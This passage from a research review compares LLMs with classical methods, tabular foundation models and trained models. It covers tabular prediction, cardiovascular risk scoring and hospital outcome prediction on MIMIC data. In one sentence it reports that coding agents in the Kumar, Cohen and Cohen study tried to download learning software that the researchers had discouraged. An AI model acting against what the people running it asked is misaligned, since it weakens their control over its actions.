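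The researchers then put the values that each model had extracted into the real formula. They measured agreement with the cardiologists' categories by weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the 20 patients to whom SCORE2 applied, kappa rose from 0.15–0.61 to 0.85–0.90, so the models had extracted the evidence correctly and made their errors afterwards. Since they had to supply the formula as well as apply it, the result does not show whether those errors came from recalling the formula or from the arithmetic. Grok-3 gave a number in all 40 cases, but in 13 of them it also chose a category that did not match the number.

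Doctors also found the task difficult. Eight doctors who classified the same 30 patients had a combined kappa of 0.52, and their individual scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. On the full set of patients, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.69 and the worst, GPT-5 Nano, scored 0.40. The doctors' scores are imprecise because they are based on only 30 patients, and kappa here measures agreement with a guideline, not success in predicting who falls ill.

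One practical response is to have the LLM read the notes and leave the calculation to ordinary software. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (2026) takes this approach with real hospital documents. Another is to train the LLM on outcomes. Lübeck, Wildberger and colleagues (2025) did this with more than half a million UK Biobank participants in *Adaptable Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction from Heterogeneous Data using Large Language Models*. Both approaches may improve predictions, but in the first the software makes the inference instead of the LLM, and in the second the LLM becomes a trained baseline.

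Maliha and Kabir (2026), in *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, instead put labelled examples in the prompt. Although the title refers to risk prediction, the task was to detect existing heart disease. They tested GPT and Gemini, without specifying the versions, on 30 patients, half of whom had the disease. Without examples, GPT classified 67% of patients correctly and Gemini 60%. With 15 examples, GPT reached 73% and Gemini 80%. A random forest trained on most of the full dataset of 1,190 records reached 93% on a larger test set.

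The test was so small that each patient counts for more than three percentage points, and the uncertainty around Gemini's 80% runs from about 63% to 90%. The patient descriptions may also have contained errors. An LLM wrote them, and the one the paper prints describes "type 4" chest pain as typical angina, whereas in the usual coding of this dataset type 4 means no chest pain.

Without examples, both models found 14 of the 15 patients with heart disease but also gave the diagnosis to many healthy people, much as GPT-4 had overestimated risk in UK Biobank. With 15 examples, Gemini found only 10 of the 15 patients but made just one false diagnosis. It may have learned from the examples how the facts relate to the disease in this dataset, or it may only have learned to give the diagnosis less often.

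## Learning a rule from a table: why accuracy falls as columns are added

When a model predicts heart risk, it combines prior knowledge about smoking and cholesterol with its analysis of the patient's details. Testing whether it can learn a rule from data alone requires removing that prior knowledge. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, did this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 tables whose columns were numbered instead of named. Each prompt contained a training table with the correct label for every row, some new rows without labels, and instructions to analyse how the columns relate to the labels and then label the new rows. The model had to learn how much weight to give each column from the examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning.

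The model could not run code or use any other tools. It could write up to 16,000 tokens, but any request that took longer than 60 seconds failed. Garnelo and Czarnecki compared the model with eight classical classifiers, including logistic regression, random forests and nearest neighbours, which gives a new row the label of the training rows most similar to it. They scored accuracy on a scale where 0 matches always guessing the most common class and 1 matches the best classical method. Across the 11 tables in the main analysis, the model averaged 0.42 on this scale and labelled 64% of rows correctly.

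### Tables the model may already know

Garnelo and Czarnecki started with 19 small datasets, 17 of them public. Some, such as Iris (measurements of three species of flower), have appeared in textbooks for decades, so a model could have memorised the answers. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) found that two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had memorised the opening rows of every dataset in the study that was public before 2021, and essentially all of Iris and Wine. Memorisation can also inflate the scores of models built for tables. *The Illusion of Generalization* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) re-examined Tabula-8B, an LLM with extra training on tables, and found that the model's best results came from datasets with widespread contamination, including some whose test rows were all in the training data.

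To detect memorisation, Garnelo and Czarnecki withheld every row of one class from the training table. With Iris, for example, the table would contain only two species, and the model would have to label flowers of the third. A method that learns only from the table must score zero, because the correct label never appears there, and all eight classical methods did. Claude recovered the labels of Iris and a breast cancer dataset almost perfectly, and many of those in Wine and a set of banknote measurements. Garnelo and Czarnecki excluded these four datasets, along with four others on which no classical method could beat guessing.

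However, a model could answer this probe correctly without remembering the dataset. It might notice that the new rows look unlike any in the table and conclude that they belong to a missing class. If the training labels are all 0 or 2, the missing label is probably 1. Given the earlier evidence, memory is the more likely explanation for Iris, but the breast cancer result is less clear. That table has 30 columns, so if the model succeeded by noticing that the new rows were different, excluding the table removed some evidence that the model can handle wide tables.

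### Four explanations that failed

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested five possible reasons for Claude's poor accuracy. One was that the classes overlap and Claude can handle only clean boundaries. To test this, they moved all the rows of one class in each table in a straight line, in five steps, until a gap separated them from another class. Every classical method succeeded at the last step. Claude improved only slightly and ended about 40% of the way from guessing to full accuracy.

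The table format might also have caused the fall in accuracy. The model received the tables as comma-separated values (CSV), written row by row, so each column's entries were scattered through the text. If the model could not follow a column down the table, it should fail even when one column contains the answer. To test this, Garnelo and Czarnecki added the correct label as an extra column, in both training and new rows, in tables with up to 60 columns. The model found the column and copied it almost without error for most table widths.

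That result shows that the model can read columns, but format can still change its classifications. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) gave seven language models the same rows as arrays, lists, sentences, JSON (a data format used by programmers) and Markdown tables. One of the models was GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning mode off. Switching from arrays to another format changed 12–21% of each model's classifications, and shuffling or reversing the columns changed 15–23%. Overall accuracy changed much less, because most of the affected rows were borderline cases that the models got right about half the time. A weighted sum doesn't depend on column order, so the models were not applying one consistently.

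Garnelo and Czarnecki next tested whether long decimals were the cause, since a model reads each one as several tokens. They rounded every value to eight, four or one decimal places, and accuracy did not change. This rules out long decimals but not a broader problem with representing quantities as strings of digits, because the rounded values were still strings of digits.

Finally, asking for fewer predictions per prompt, in case the model had too many to make at once, did not raise the score. It was 0.41 when the new rows were split into halves or quarters, each with its own prompt, and 0.42 when they were all in one prompt.

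### The same information in more columns

The fifth explanation was the number of columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested it using random projection, which replaces the columns of a table with a chosen number of new ones. Each new column is a weighted sum of all the old columns, with weights drawn at random. Comparing narrow tables with wide ones would not test the explanation, because they also differ in other ways.

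Suppose a table has two columns, x₁ and x₂, and a row belongs to class 1 whenever x₁ is larger than x₂. The following invented example has four columns instead of two.

| | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂ | z₂ = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ | z₃ = 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ | z₄ = 0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A (class 1) | 3 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Row B (class 0) | 1 | 3 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

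The model receives only the four z columns. No single column reliably gives the class, but together they still determine it. In terms of these columns, the old rule puts a row in class 1 whenever z₁ − 0.7z₂ is above zero. This sum is 1.7 − 0.84 = 0.86 for row A and 1.1 − 1.96 = −0.86 for row B. The columns z₃ and z₄ add no new information, so a method that can find a weighted sum should do as well with four columns as with two.

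Projection can also reduce the number of columns, for example from 60 to 8. This loses some information, but rows that were close together tend to stay close together, so much of the pattern remains.

Garnelo and Czarnecki first projected the 11 tables to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to each table's original number of columns. Wider versions kept more of the original information, and the classical methods either held steady or improved. Of the nine methods, only Claude got worse. Its score fell by about 0.009 per column on average, which would add up to nearly 0.3 between 2 and 34 columns. From about 16 columns upwards, it did no better than guessing the most common class on most tables, and sometimes did worse. Scores varied widely around this trend (the correlation between columns and score was only −0.21), but they tended to fall on every table.

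A cleaner version of the test started from 20 artificial tasks with two columns each and expanded them to as many as 64 columns. As in the worked example, every expanded table contained the same information as the original. The accuracy of the classical methods again held steady or improved, while Claude's fell quickly.

In the needle-in-a-haystack test with the answer column, the model could still find and copy that column when there were 60, so the text was not simply too long to read. It did badly at combining many columns that each carry a little of the answer. One of the 11 tables was an artificial dataset with 32 columns in which a weighted sum determined every label without noise. The model failed on that too as the number of columns grew.

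### From nearby points to no recognisable method

Researchers can map what the model has learned when the table has only two columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude 60 labelled points from each of the 20 artificial tasks, which included spirals, rings and checkerboards. They then asked it to label a grid of 400 points, repeated this ten times in different orders, and took the majority answer for each point.

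Of the classical methods, a Gaussian process agreed with Claude most often, on 91.6% of the grid. It labels a point mainly by the labels of nearby training points, giving closer points more weight. Copying the label of the nearest training point gave 91.0% agreement. Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, also resembled distance-based methods.

This kind of prediction is hard to classify as either logical reasoning or pattern matching. Judging a point by its neighbours is a form of matching, but the neighbours come from the prompt rather than the training text, and the procedure works for any subject. The model therefore does learn from the evidence it is given when the table has few columns.

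The resemblance disappeared on the main benchmark. Garnelo and Czarnecki compared Claude's predictions with those of 252 versions of classical methods, and the closest version matched only 64.8% of them. Claude labelled about 64% of rows correctly, so its predictions matched the closest version only slightly more often than they matched the true labels. Garnelo and Czarnecki also tested whether Claude was using an ordinary method but guessing more often as the tables grew wider. They replaced some of each classical method's predictions with the most common class, at a rate that could vary with the number of columns, but this raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points.

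The model may still have been guessing in some other way, and part of the mismatch may be chance. It chose its tokens partly at random, so it would not always have given the same answer to the same prompt. The model's explanations are little help in settling this, because on some tasks the rule it gave did not fit its predictions.

### How much the result can bear

The amount of arithmetic may explain much of the collapse in accuracy. Sonar, the widest table, has 208 rows and 60 columns, and about 166 of the rows are used for training. Finding the nearest neighbour of one new row requires comparing all 60 of its values with those in each training row, which takes about 10,000 subtractions. The same procedure takes 120 subtractions in the two-column tasks.

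No model could write out that much calculation in 16,000 tokens, let alone in 60 seconds. The model had to do most of it inside the network, where the computation per token is limited. Splitting the new rows into quarters gave the model up to four times the budget for each prediction, but even ten rows of Sonar would need about 100,000 subtractions. So the failure of smaller batches to help does not show that a much larger budget would be useless.

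The result is therefore strong evidence about what this model can do by reading a table, but weaker evidence about whether it reasons. A statistician without a calculator could not fit a regression to 10,000 numbers by reading them either, and Garnelo and Czarnecki had no human comparison group. But lack of computation doesn't fully explain the poor results, because a model that could not find a pattern could still have guessed the most common class every time, and on some wide tables Claude did worse than it would have by doing so.

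Qwen was tested only on the two-column tasks, so the evidence on the effect of adding columns comes from a single Claude model, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger ones. The datasets were also small, partly because large ones do not fit in the context window. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a table of 100,000 rows and 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens, while Claude accepts about a million.

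The authors also have a commercial interest. Garnelo works for Fundamental, which builds models for tables, and the two wrote its white paper, *Developing Foundation Models for Real-World Tabular Data*, which they cite when they recommend such models over LLMs. The experiments are specific enough for others to repeat, which matters more than who ran them, but no neutral party has yet made a thorough comparison. Çelik and Purucker acknowledge this gap in *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?*, even though they work for Prior Labs, another company that sells tabular models. They attribute it to the cost of running LLMs on thousands of rows and the likelihood that LLMs have memorised the public datasets.

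### More examples, little improvement

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), who are not affiliated with a company that makes tabular models, found a similar weakness in GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. In *Robustness is Important*, they generated data from a weighted sum of ten variables with a little random noise, and asked the model to predict the total for new rows. The model could not rely on memory or medical knowledge, because the data were new and the variables were called X0 to X9.

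| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting the mean | 1.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 10 examples in the prompt | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 20 examples | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 500 examples | 0.93 |
| Nearest neighbours, 4,000 examples | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 0.12 |
| Linear regression, 4,000 examples | 0.08 |

By a standard formula, a linear regression fitted to only 20 of these examples would have an average error of about 0.12. GPT-4o-mini did no better with 500, so the baselines' extra data does not explain why it did worse than they did. Its predictions were more accurate than guessing the mean, so it had learned something from the first ten examples, but it failed to use the other 490. Its predictions also depended on the variables' names, which a regression ignores. Renaming X0 to "First_Variable", and so on, changed the size of the error by 26–29% on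 these data, and by 82% in one test with differently distributed values.

The fine-tuned version did nearly as well as regression, so the network can represent a weighted sum of ten variables. However, it could not find the weights from examples in a prompt.

Real tables with meaningful names show the same plateau. Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, collected results from 126 students who tested two small GPT-4.1 models on 18 business and health datasets. Giving the models five examples instead of none reduced the error noticeably, but in a separate test, increasing the number from 1 to 20 mostly made little difference. Classical models kept improving with more data, and in 86% of comparisons they overtook the best LLM set-up without needing more data than the dataset contained. Where the crossover fell within the range of data tested, it typically came at about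 6% of the training rows.

The gap remains in newer models. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best LLM, GPT-6 Luna, scored 62.5 on a measure of classification accuracy that weights each class equally, while the best classifier trained on all the available rows scored 80. With about 64 or more labelled rows, trained models matched or beat every LLM given the same rows in its prompt. With very few rows, the LLMs' information about what the columns mean can outweigh their weakness at learning from data.

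None of these studies adequately tests long reasoning. Liu and colleagues and Ding used models without a reasoning mode, Zhang and colleagues switched it off, and Garnelo and Czarnecki's time limit left little room for it. A model with hours to work through a table in writing might do much better. Fitting a regression this way would be expensive, but it would show whether models are limited by their method or by the space they have to carry it out.

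### Transformers trained on tables

LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network in which each part of the input can draw on information from the other parts. Tabular foundation models show that transformers can combine many columns, so the architecture does not rule out training LLMs to do the same. Like an LLM with examples in its prompt, a tabular foundation model takes in a labelled table along with new rows and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights.

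The difference comes mostly from training. TabPFN, the best-known family, is trained on artificial tables that a program generates from many different rules. In each table, the network must predict hidden labels from visible ones, and it can do well across all the tables only by learning a general procedure for finding rules in data. The network also receives numbers as quantities rather than strings of digits.

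According to Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the latest version handles up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. It ranked first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, although tuned conventional networks still did better on very large tables and on some data whose test rows came from a later period or a new group. *TabICLv2* (2026) offers support from outside the company. It describes an openly available rival that, without any tuning, ranked second on TabArena's 24 datasets with two classes, behind AutoGluon, which had four hours to train and combine many conventional models.

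These models can still be sensitive to presentation. Liu and colleagues found that an earlier version of TabPFN also changed its predictions when they made changes irrelevant to the task. But the models' performance rules out the simplest explanation for the fall in accuracy as columns are added, that a transformer cannot learn a rule from a wide table in a single pass.

They don't read tables as text, so they leave open whether the text format is the cause. One way to find out is to keep the text format and change the training. In *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a small general-purpose LLM with about a billion weights, on billions of records of Visa payments, each with hundreds of columns written out as text. The model had to pick out rare cases of a kind that Visa does not disclose, while wrongly flagging no more than a fixed share of the other cases.

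The fine-tuned model found 38.3% of these cases, slightly more than the 37.5% found by Visa's specialised model for the task. Leading LLMs without fine-tuning found none. Given 800,000 example rows, TabPFN-3, the version before TabPFN-3.5, found only 3.2% and the openly available TabICLv2 found 4.0%, so tabular foundation models also perform poorly on some wide tables. Nobody outside Visa can check these figures because the data are secret, but they suggest that an ordinary language model can combine hundreds of columns written as text once training has set the weights.

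Training an LLM on many different tables, to teach it how to learn from them, has helped less. One such model, described in *TabGemma* (2025), improved steadily as the researchers put more rows in its prompt, but AutoGluon's lead over it grew as tables gained rows and columns. The researchers attributed this partly to the limit on how much text the model could take in, so the effect of more columns is hard to separate from the effect of a longer prompt.

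### Letting the model write code

All these results concern models that predict directly. An LLM that can run code can instead write a program that fits a rule to the data, without having to keep track of 10,000 numbers itself. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) tested coding agents, which are LLMs that write and run programs on their own. The agents received 250 labelled rows from each of seven datasets and had to produce a short, readable program that classifies new rows.

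Claude Code with Opus 5 made errors on 23.0% of new rows and the best version of OpenAI's Codex on 22.9%, slightly fewer than the 24.3% for SLIPPER, a conventional program for learning rules. The smallest Claude model did clearly worse than SLIPPER, at 28.1%. The agents often wrote programs to search for a rule rather than studying the rows and writing one down themselves. Several tried to download existing learning software, which the researchers had discouraged.

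Kumar and colleagues also showed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 100 rows at a time and asked it for a single rule, which software then checked against the full training table. In development tests, showing it 200 or 400 rows instead made the rules slightly worse, apparently because the model estimated statistics less accurately from the longer table. Giving it statistics that software had calculated from all the rows improved the rules. Both effects fit the findings of Garnelo and Czarnecki, since the model was weak at arithmetic on a large table but could use the results when software did the calculations.

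Fu, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *TabFM-Auto*. They gave an agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash up to six hours on each TabArena dataset to train and combine models of any kind. They also had the same agent prepare data for TabFM, a tabular foundation model from Google, where most of the researchers work. The ratings below use the Elo system from chess, in which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three out of four comparisons.

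| Method | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1360 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned | 1420 |
| Agent writing its own machine learning code | 1469 |
| AutoGluon 1.3, four hours | 1490 |
| TabFM alone | 1785 |
| TabFM with data prepared by the agent | 1980 |

The LLM lost to classical methods when it worked without code, but with code it beat well-tuned versions of two of the best. The drop in accuracy as columns are added therefore no longer matters in practice wherever a model is allowed to run programs. The finding itself still stands, because the trained models found the weights and the LLM chose which models to train.

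As the last row of the table shows, the LLM's knowledge helped most on datasets with recognisable columns. TabFM ignores column names, but the agent could read them and add new columns based on their meaning. On a dataset about aircraft wing noise, the agent recognised the physical quantities and added standard acoustics formulas, which cut the error by about a sixth. The agent's changes reduced TabFM's error by 8.2% across the 17 datasets with recognisable columns, but by only 2–3% on datasets with anonymous or generic columns.

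## Predicting outcomes from hospital records: untrained and trained language models compared

Unlike data with numbered columns, hospital records let an LLM use its medical knowledge, because its training text included a great deal about findings such as a high lactate level. Hospitals also hold the outcomes of hundreds of thousands of past patients, so researchers can test an LLM before and after training it on them. If it predicts badly before this training and well after it, researchers need to work out what the untrained model lacked.

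### Turning a record into text

Hospitals store most events in a patient's care as a code with a time and sometimes a measured value. A program can replace each code with its official description and list the events in order, with the time between them. An extract might read "chronic kidney disease; 2 hours; lactate 4.1 mmol/L; 20 minutes; norepinephrine". The prompt contains this list followed by a question, such as whether the patient will die before leaving hospital, return within 30 days or stay longer than a week.

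Most of the studies below use MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records up to 2022 from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Some use its predecessor, MIMIC-III, which covers intensive care from 2001 to 2012. Much of the evidence therefore comes from one American hospital.

### Scoring predictions of rare outcomes

AUROC can make a model look better than it is when the outcome is rare, as death in hospital is. Suppose 280 of 10,000 patients die, and a model raises an alarm for 80% of those who die and 10% of those who survive. Because survivors far outnumber deaths, the model raises 972 false alarms and only 224 correct ones, so fewer than one in five alarms is correct.

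Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (here 19%), and recall is the share of deaths that the alarm catches (80%). AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores the frequency of the outcome (here 0.028) instead of 0.5. AUPRC figures are therefore comparable only when the outcomes are about equally common.

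Several studies also report the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort the predictions into bins, measure the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. A perfect score is zero, but a model can reach it by predicting the overall rate for every patient.

### One network before and after training

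Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, compared untrained and trained versions of Mistral-7B, an open model from 2024 with about 7 billion weights. They used MIMIC-IV records of about 365,000 patients and put each patient's records in either the training data or the test data, never both. At admission, the model had to predict whether the patient would die in the intensive care unit (ICU) or in hospital, and at discharge, whether the patient would return to the ICU or the hospital.

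In the zero-shot test, the team instructed the model to answer with a single digit, 1 for yes or 0 for no, without writing out any reasoning. They used the probability the model gave to "1" as the risk score.

The team fine-tuned Mistral in two stages. They first trained it to predict the next token in the training patients' records, without outcome labels. They then added a final layer that computes a weighted sum of the network's internal values, and trained this layer and a small set of extra weights inside the network on known outcomes. The table gives AUROCs.

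| Method | ICU death | Return to ICU | Hospital death | Readmission in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, zero-shot | 0.559 | 0.539 | 0.627 | 0.528 |
| Mistral-7B unchanged, with a trained final layer | 0.778 | 0.718 | 0.848 | 0.703 |
| XGBoost | 0.817 | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.742 |
| Transformer trained from scratch on codes | 0.866 | 0.773 | 0.911 | 0.765 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on text | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 |
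| *Share of test cases with the outcome* | 7.7% | 14.3% | 2.8% | 21.2% |

The untrained model did little better than guessing on three of the four tasks, and the fine-tuned model did best on all four. The methods differ more in AUPRC than in AUROC. For hospital death, AUPRC was 0.048 for the untrained model, 0.235 for XGBoost and 0.333 for the fine-tuned model. Even the fine-tuned model would therefore raise many false alarms, despite its AUROC of 0.932.

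XGBoost was at a disadvantage because it received only a count of each code, with no laboratory values or order of events. When the team also removed the measured values from Mistral's text, the fine-tuned model still beat XGBoost on every task, by 0.010 to 0.046. The transformer trained from scratch is a stronger baseline because it had values and times, and the fine-tuned model beat it by only 0.010 to 0.021.

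The result most relevant to the dispute comes from the unchanged Mistral with a trained final layer, which scored 0.848 for predicting hospital death, compared with 0.627 when the model wrote its predictions as digits. The untrained network had already turned each record into internal values that a simple sum could use to rank patients, but the model made poor use of them when it answered directly. The comparison is imperfect because the zero-shot test used the instruction-trained version of Mistral and the other test used the base version. The final layer also learned from about 279,000 admissions, so it may have done much of the work of combining those values itself.

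### Plain words and bare codes

To find out how much the words contribute, Gupta and colleagues repeated Mistral's two stages of training with a new token in place of each medical code's description. The model had to learn what these tokens meant from the hospital data alone. The AUROC for ICU death fell from 0.887 to 0.772. It fell by 0.091 for return to the ICU, 0.061 for hospital death and only 0.009 for 30-day readmission. Both versions used the same network, so its size cannot explain why the model did better with descriptions.

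This control probably overstates the value of language. The transformer trained from scratch also worked from codes and reached 0.866 for ICU death, so removing the words does not have to lower the score by 0.115. Mistral may have had too little training on the new tokens, since its first stage of training took about 5 hours on one graphics processor and the transformer's took 96.

Two other controls also suggest that the meaning of the descriptions matters. Replacing each description with a meaningless identifier gave a score of 0.766 for ICU death, and shuffling descriptions among events of the same type gave 0.791. Deleting the measured values lowered the score by 0.036, while deleting the written time intervals barely changed it.

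Unlike a regression, Mistral depends on what its inputs are called, and some of its accuracy comes from associations it learned from text. We would expect this whether the model matches patterns or reasons from what it knows. A doctor would also predict badly if someone replaced "cardiac arrest" with a random code.

### Closing the gap in two steps

*TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions from vital signs and laboratory results taken at irregular intervals. For four of its five datasets, the task was to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. For the fifth, P19, it was to predict whether sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would begin within six hours. The terms of use for MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and one other dataset forbid sending records to outside LLM services, so the team could test OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (November 2025, size undisclosed) only on P19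 and P12, a dataset of ICU patients.

Without training, GPT-5.1 had an AUPRC of 0.493 on P12, compared with 0.563 for GRU-D, a 2018 neural network designed for irregular measurements. On P19, GPT-5.1 scored 0.093 and GRU-D scored 0.566. GPT-5.1's AUROC of 0.722 for sepsis seems tolerable, but few of its alarms would have been right.

The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025 with 4 billion weights. For each training patient, a stronger LLM wrote two short arguments, one listing the evidence for the outcome and the other the evidence against it. The team trained Qwen to write both arguments and then give the correct answer as a single digit, with no verdict in between. They used the probability of that digit as the predicted risk.

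The second step was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own arguments and training made those that earned a high reward more likely. The reward depended on whether patients with the outcome received higher log-odds than those without it. A separate part of the training fitted the probability of the final digit directly to the known outcomes. The figures below are averages over the five datasets.

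| Model | AUPRC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.208 | 0.512 |
| gpt-oss-120b, untrained (120 billion weights, 2025) | 0.313 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning | 0.553 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 0.574 | 0.038 |
| GRU-D | 0.555 | – |

Fine-tuning closed almost the whole gap in ranking, and the small trained model far outperformed an untrained one 30 times its size. Reinforcement learning improved the ranking only slightly but removed most of the calibration error. Some of the calibration error after fine-tuning probably came from the training data, because the team had included extra examples of patients with the rare outcome. A model trained on such a mixture will overestimate the probability of that outcome.

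Most of the gain came from training on the outcomes, not from the written arguments. On P12, fine-tuning Qwen to give only the answer raised its AUPRC from 0.267 to 0.534. Adding both arguments raised it to 0.564, a further gain not much larger than the variation between runs.

### When written reasoning does harm

Reasoning in writing before answering has often made untrained models worse at predicting outcomes from hospital records, although it should help a model that carries out inference. In *GLoC-EHR*, Shin and Kim (2026) asked two models to predict death, a long stay and readmission from MIMIC-IV records. With written reasoning, average AUROC fell from 0.664 to 0.567 for Llama-3.3-70B (70 billion weights, 2024) and from 0.646 to 0.530 for Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion, 2025).

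Jang and colleagues found a likely cause when they gave gpt-oss-120b the records of 3,228 patients. When the model reasoned before answering, it assigned a probability of at least 0.9998 to its chosen answer for every patient. About 72% of its rationales ended with a verdict, such as a statement that the patient would probably die. Such a verdict nearly determines the next token, so a patient at moderate risk gets almost the same score as one who is close to death.

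Much of the fall in AUROC could therefore come from losing the gradations between yes and no, rather than from worse judgement. For hospital death, Llama's AUROC was 0.827 when it answered directly and 0.678 after reasoning. If the predicted risks behind the 0.827 follow a bell curve both among patients who died and among those who survived, reducing them to yes or no at the best cut-off lowers the AUROC to about 0.75. A badly placed cut-off lowers it further.

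The loss of intermediate scores is only part of the explanation. Jang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to give reasons for only one outcome. Even when they averaged ten answers per patient to restore intermediate scores, its AUPRC on P12 was 0.431, against 0.534 for the version that gave no reasons. A weighted sum needs both the terms that raise the risk and those that lower it, and a one-sided argument leaves out one of these groups.

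Training can fix most of this. Shin and Kim connected Qwen3-1.7B to a separate network that compresses the patient's record. They first fine-tuned it on rationales written by a teacher model that already knew each patient's outcome, but the average AUROC was only 0.658. Nearly all the model's probabilities were below 0.02 or above 0.98, perhaps because it had learned to sound as certain as a teacher that knew the outcomes. Reinforcement learning then raised the AUROC to 0.866. A version trained to answer without giving reasons reached 0.873, so written reasoning did not improve accuracy even after training.

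### Where untrained models come close

The gap between untrained and trained models varies by outcome. *REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 LLMs from 2024 and 2025 with six conventional models on seven outcomes in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. On MIMIC-III, the best conventional model had a higher AUROC than every LLM on every outcome, but for death in hospital the best LLM, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was only 0.04 behind.

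The LLMs did far worse at predicting readmission. Thirteen of the 15 scored below 0.5, so reversing their rankings would have improved them. The way the study defined readmission may explain this. It used the same patients for all seven outcomes, and 27% of them died in hospital. Those patients could not return, so they would appear in the data as "not readmitted". An LLM that gives the sickest patients the highest risk of readmission would rank many of the patients who died at the top. For example, a model that scored 0.60 among survivors but ranked a patient who died above a readmitted one four times out of five would have an overall AUROC of just under 0.48. A trained model would soon learn that the sickest patients are rarely recorded as readmitted.

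Labelled examples in the prompt raised the readmission AUROC of three LLMs by 0.06 to 0.08, but none of the three matched the conventional models. Written reasoning raised the AUROC of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights, 2025) from 0.43 to only 0.52.

*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest zero-shot result. Its model, also called MedJev, has 9 billion parameters and gives a probability in one pass, with no written reasoning. It is derived from Qwen3.5-9B, a general model also from 2026, which the study tested too. The table compares AUROCs for the most commonly tested outcomes. The studies used different patients, so each LLM is comparable only with the trained model in its own row.

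| Study | Untrained LLM | Hospital death | 30-day readmission | Trained model (death, readmission) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Mistral-7B (2024) | 0.627 | 0.528 | XGBoost (0.868, 0.742) |
| Shin and Kim | Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 0.827 | 0.527 | LightGBM (0.953, 0.776) |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025, size undisclosed) | 0.870 | 0.467 | Logistic regression (0.908, 0.733) |
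| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 0.899 | 0.650 | XGBoost (0.902, 0.684) |
| Lee and colleagues | MedJev (2026) | 0.926 | 0.671 | XGBoost (0.902, 0.684) |

MedJev's lead over XGBoost in predicting hospital death is not statistically significant. XGBoost was trained on at most 1,000 labelled patients, of whom only about 25 would have died. The LightGBM model in the table, which was trained on far more data, reached 0.953 on a similar task. Lee and colleagues had adapted MedJev on clinical notes from the hospital that supplied the test patients, so it may have learned local patterns without labels for these tasks. The team did not adapt Qwen3.5-9B in this way, and it still nearly matched XGBoost.

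MedJev's probabilities were far too high, as GPT-4's were on UK Biobank. MedJev predicted an average risk of death of 31%, but 2.6% of patients died. The team corrected this by fitting two numbers to local outcomes, one that multiplies the log-odds and one that is added to them. The calibration error fell from 0.286 to 0.007, and the ranking of patients by risk did not change.

MedJev did worse at predicting hospitals' decisions. Two hours after a patient arrived in the emergency department, it predicted admission with an AUROC of 0.742, against 0.824 for XGBoost. Lee and colleagues suggest that admission depends on local policy and resources as well as illness. XGBoost needed about 100 labelled visits to match MedJev on this task, but it never matched MedJev at predicting deaths.

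Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) report another exception in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, this time using doctors' and nurses' notes. They tested models on 500 questions about what would happen next, such as whether a patient would need dialysis. Before training, gpt-oss-120b's probabilities were about as accurate overall as predicting 24.8% for every question. Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised its AUROC from 0.699 to 0.799 and cut its calibration error from 0.127 to 0.040. But GPT-5 (2025, size undisclosed) had an AUROC of 0.795 and a calibration error of 0.042 with no training on the task.

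The test is small because its 500 questions came from roughly 50 hospital admissions. Another LLM wrote the questions and decided the answers, and the researchers did not compare the LLMs with a conventional model. The researchers also work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software they used for the training. Even so, GPT-5's result suggests that a stronger model may already have much of the ability that a weaker one gains from training.

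### Missing weights or missing logic

Mistral-7B's success after training, like that of the model trained on Visa payments, shows that an LLM can combine hundreds of facts into a good prediction. Mistral may therefore have failed zero-shot more because it didn't know how much each fact counts for these patients and this outcome than because it couldn't combine evidence. This would explain why untrained models do best on death, where textbook knowledge of severe illness carries over between hospitals, and worst on readmission and admission, which depend more on local practice.

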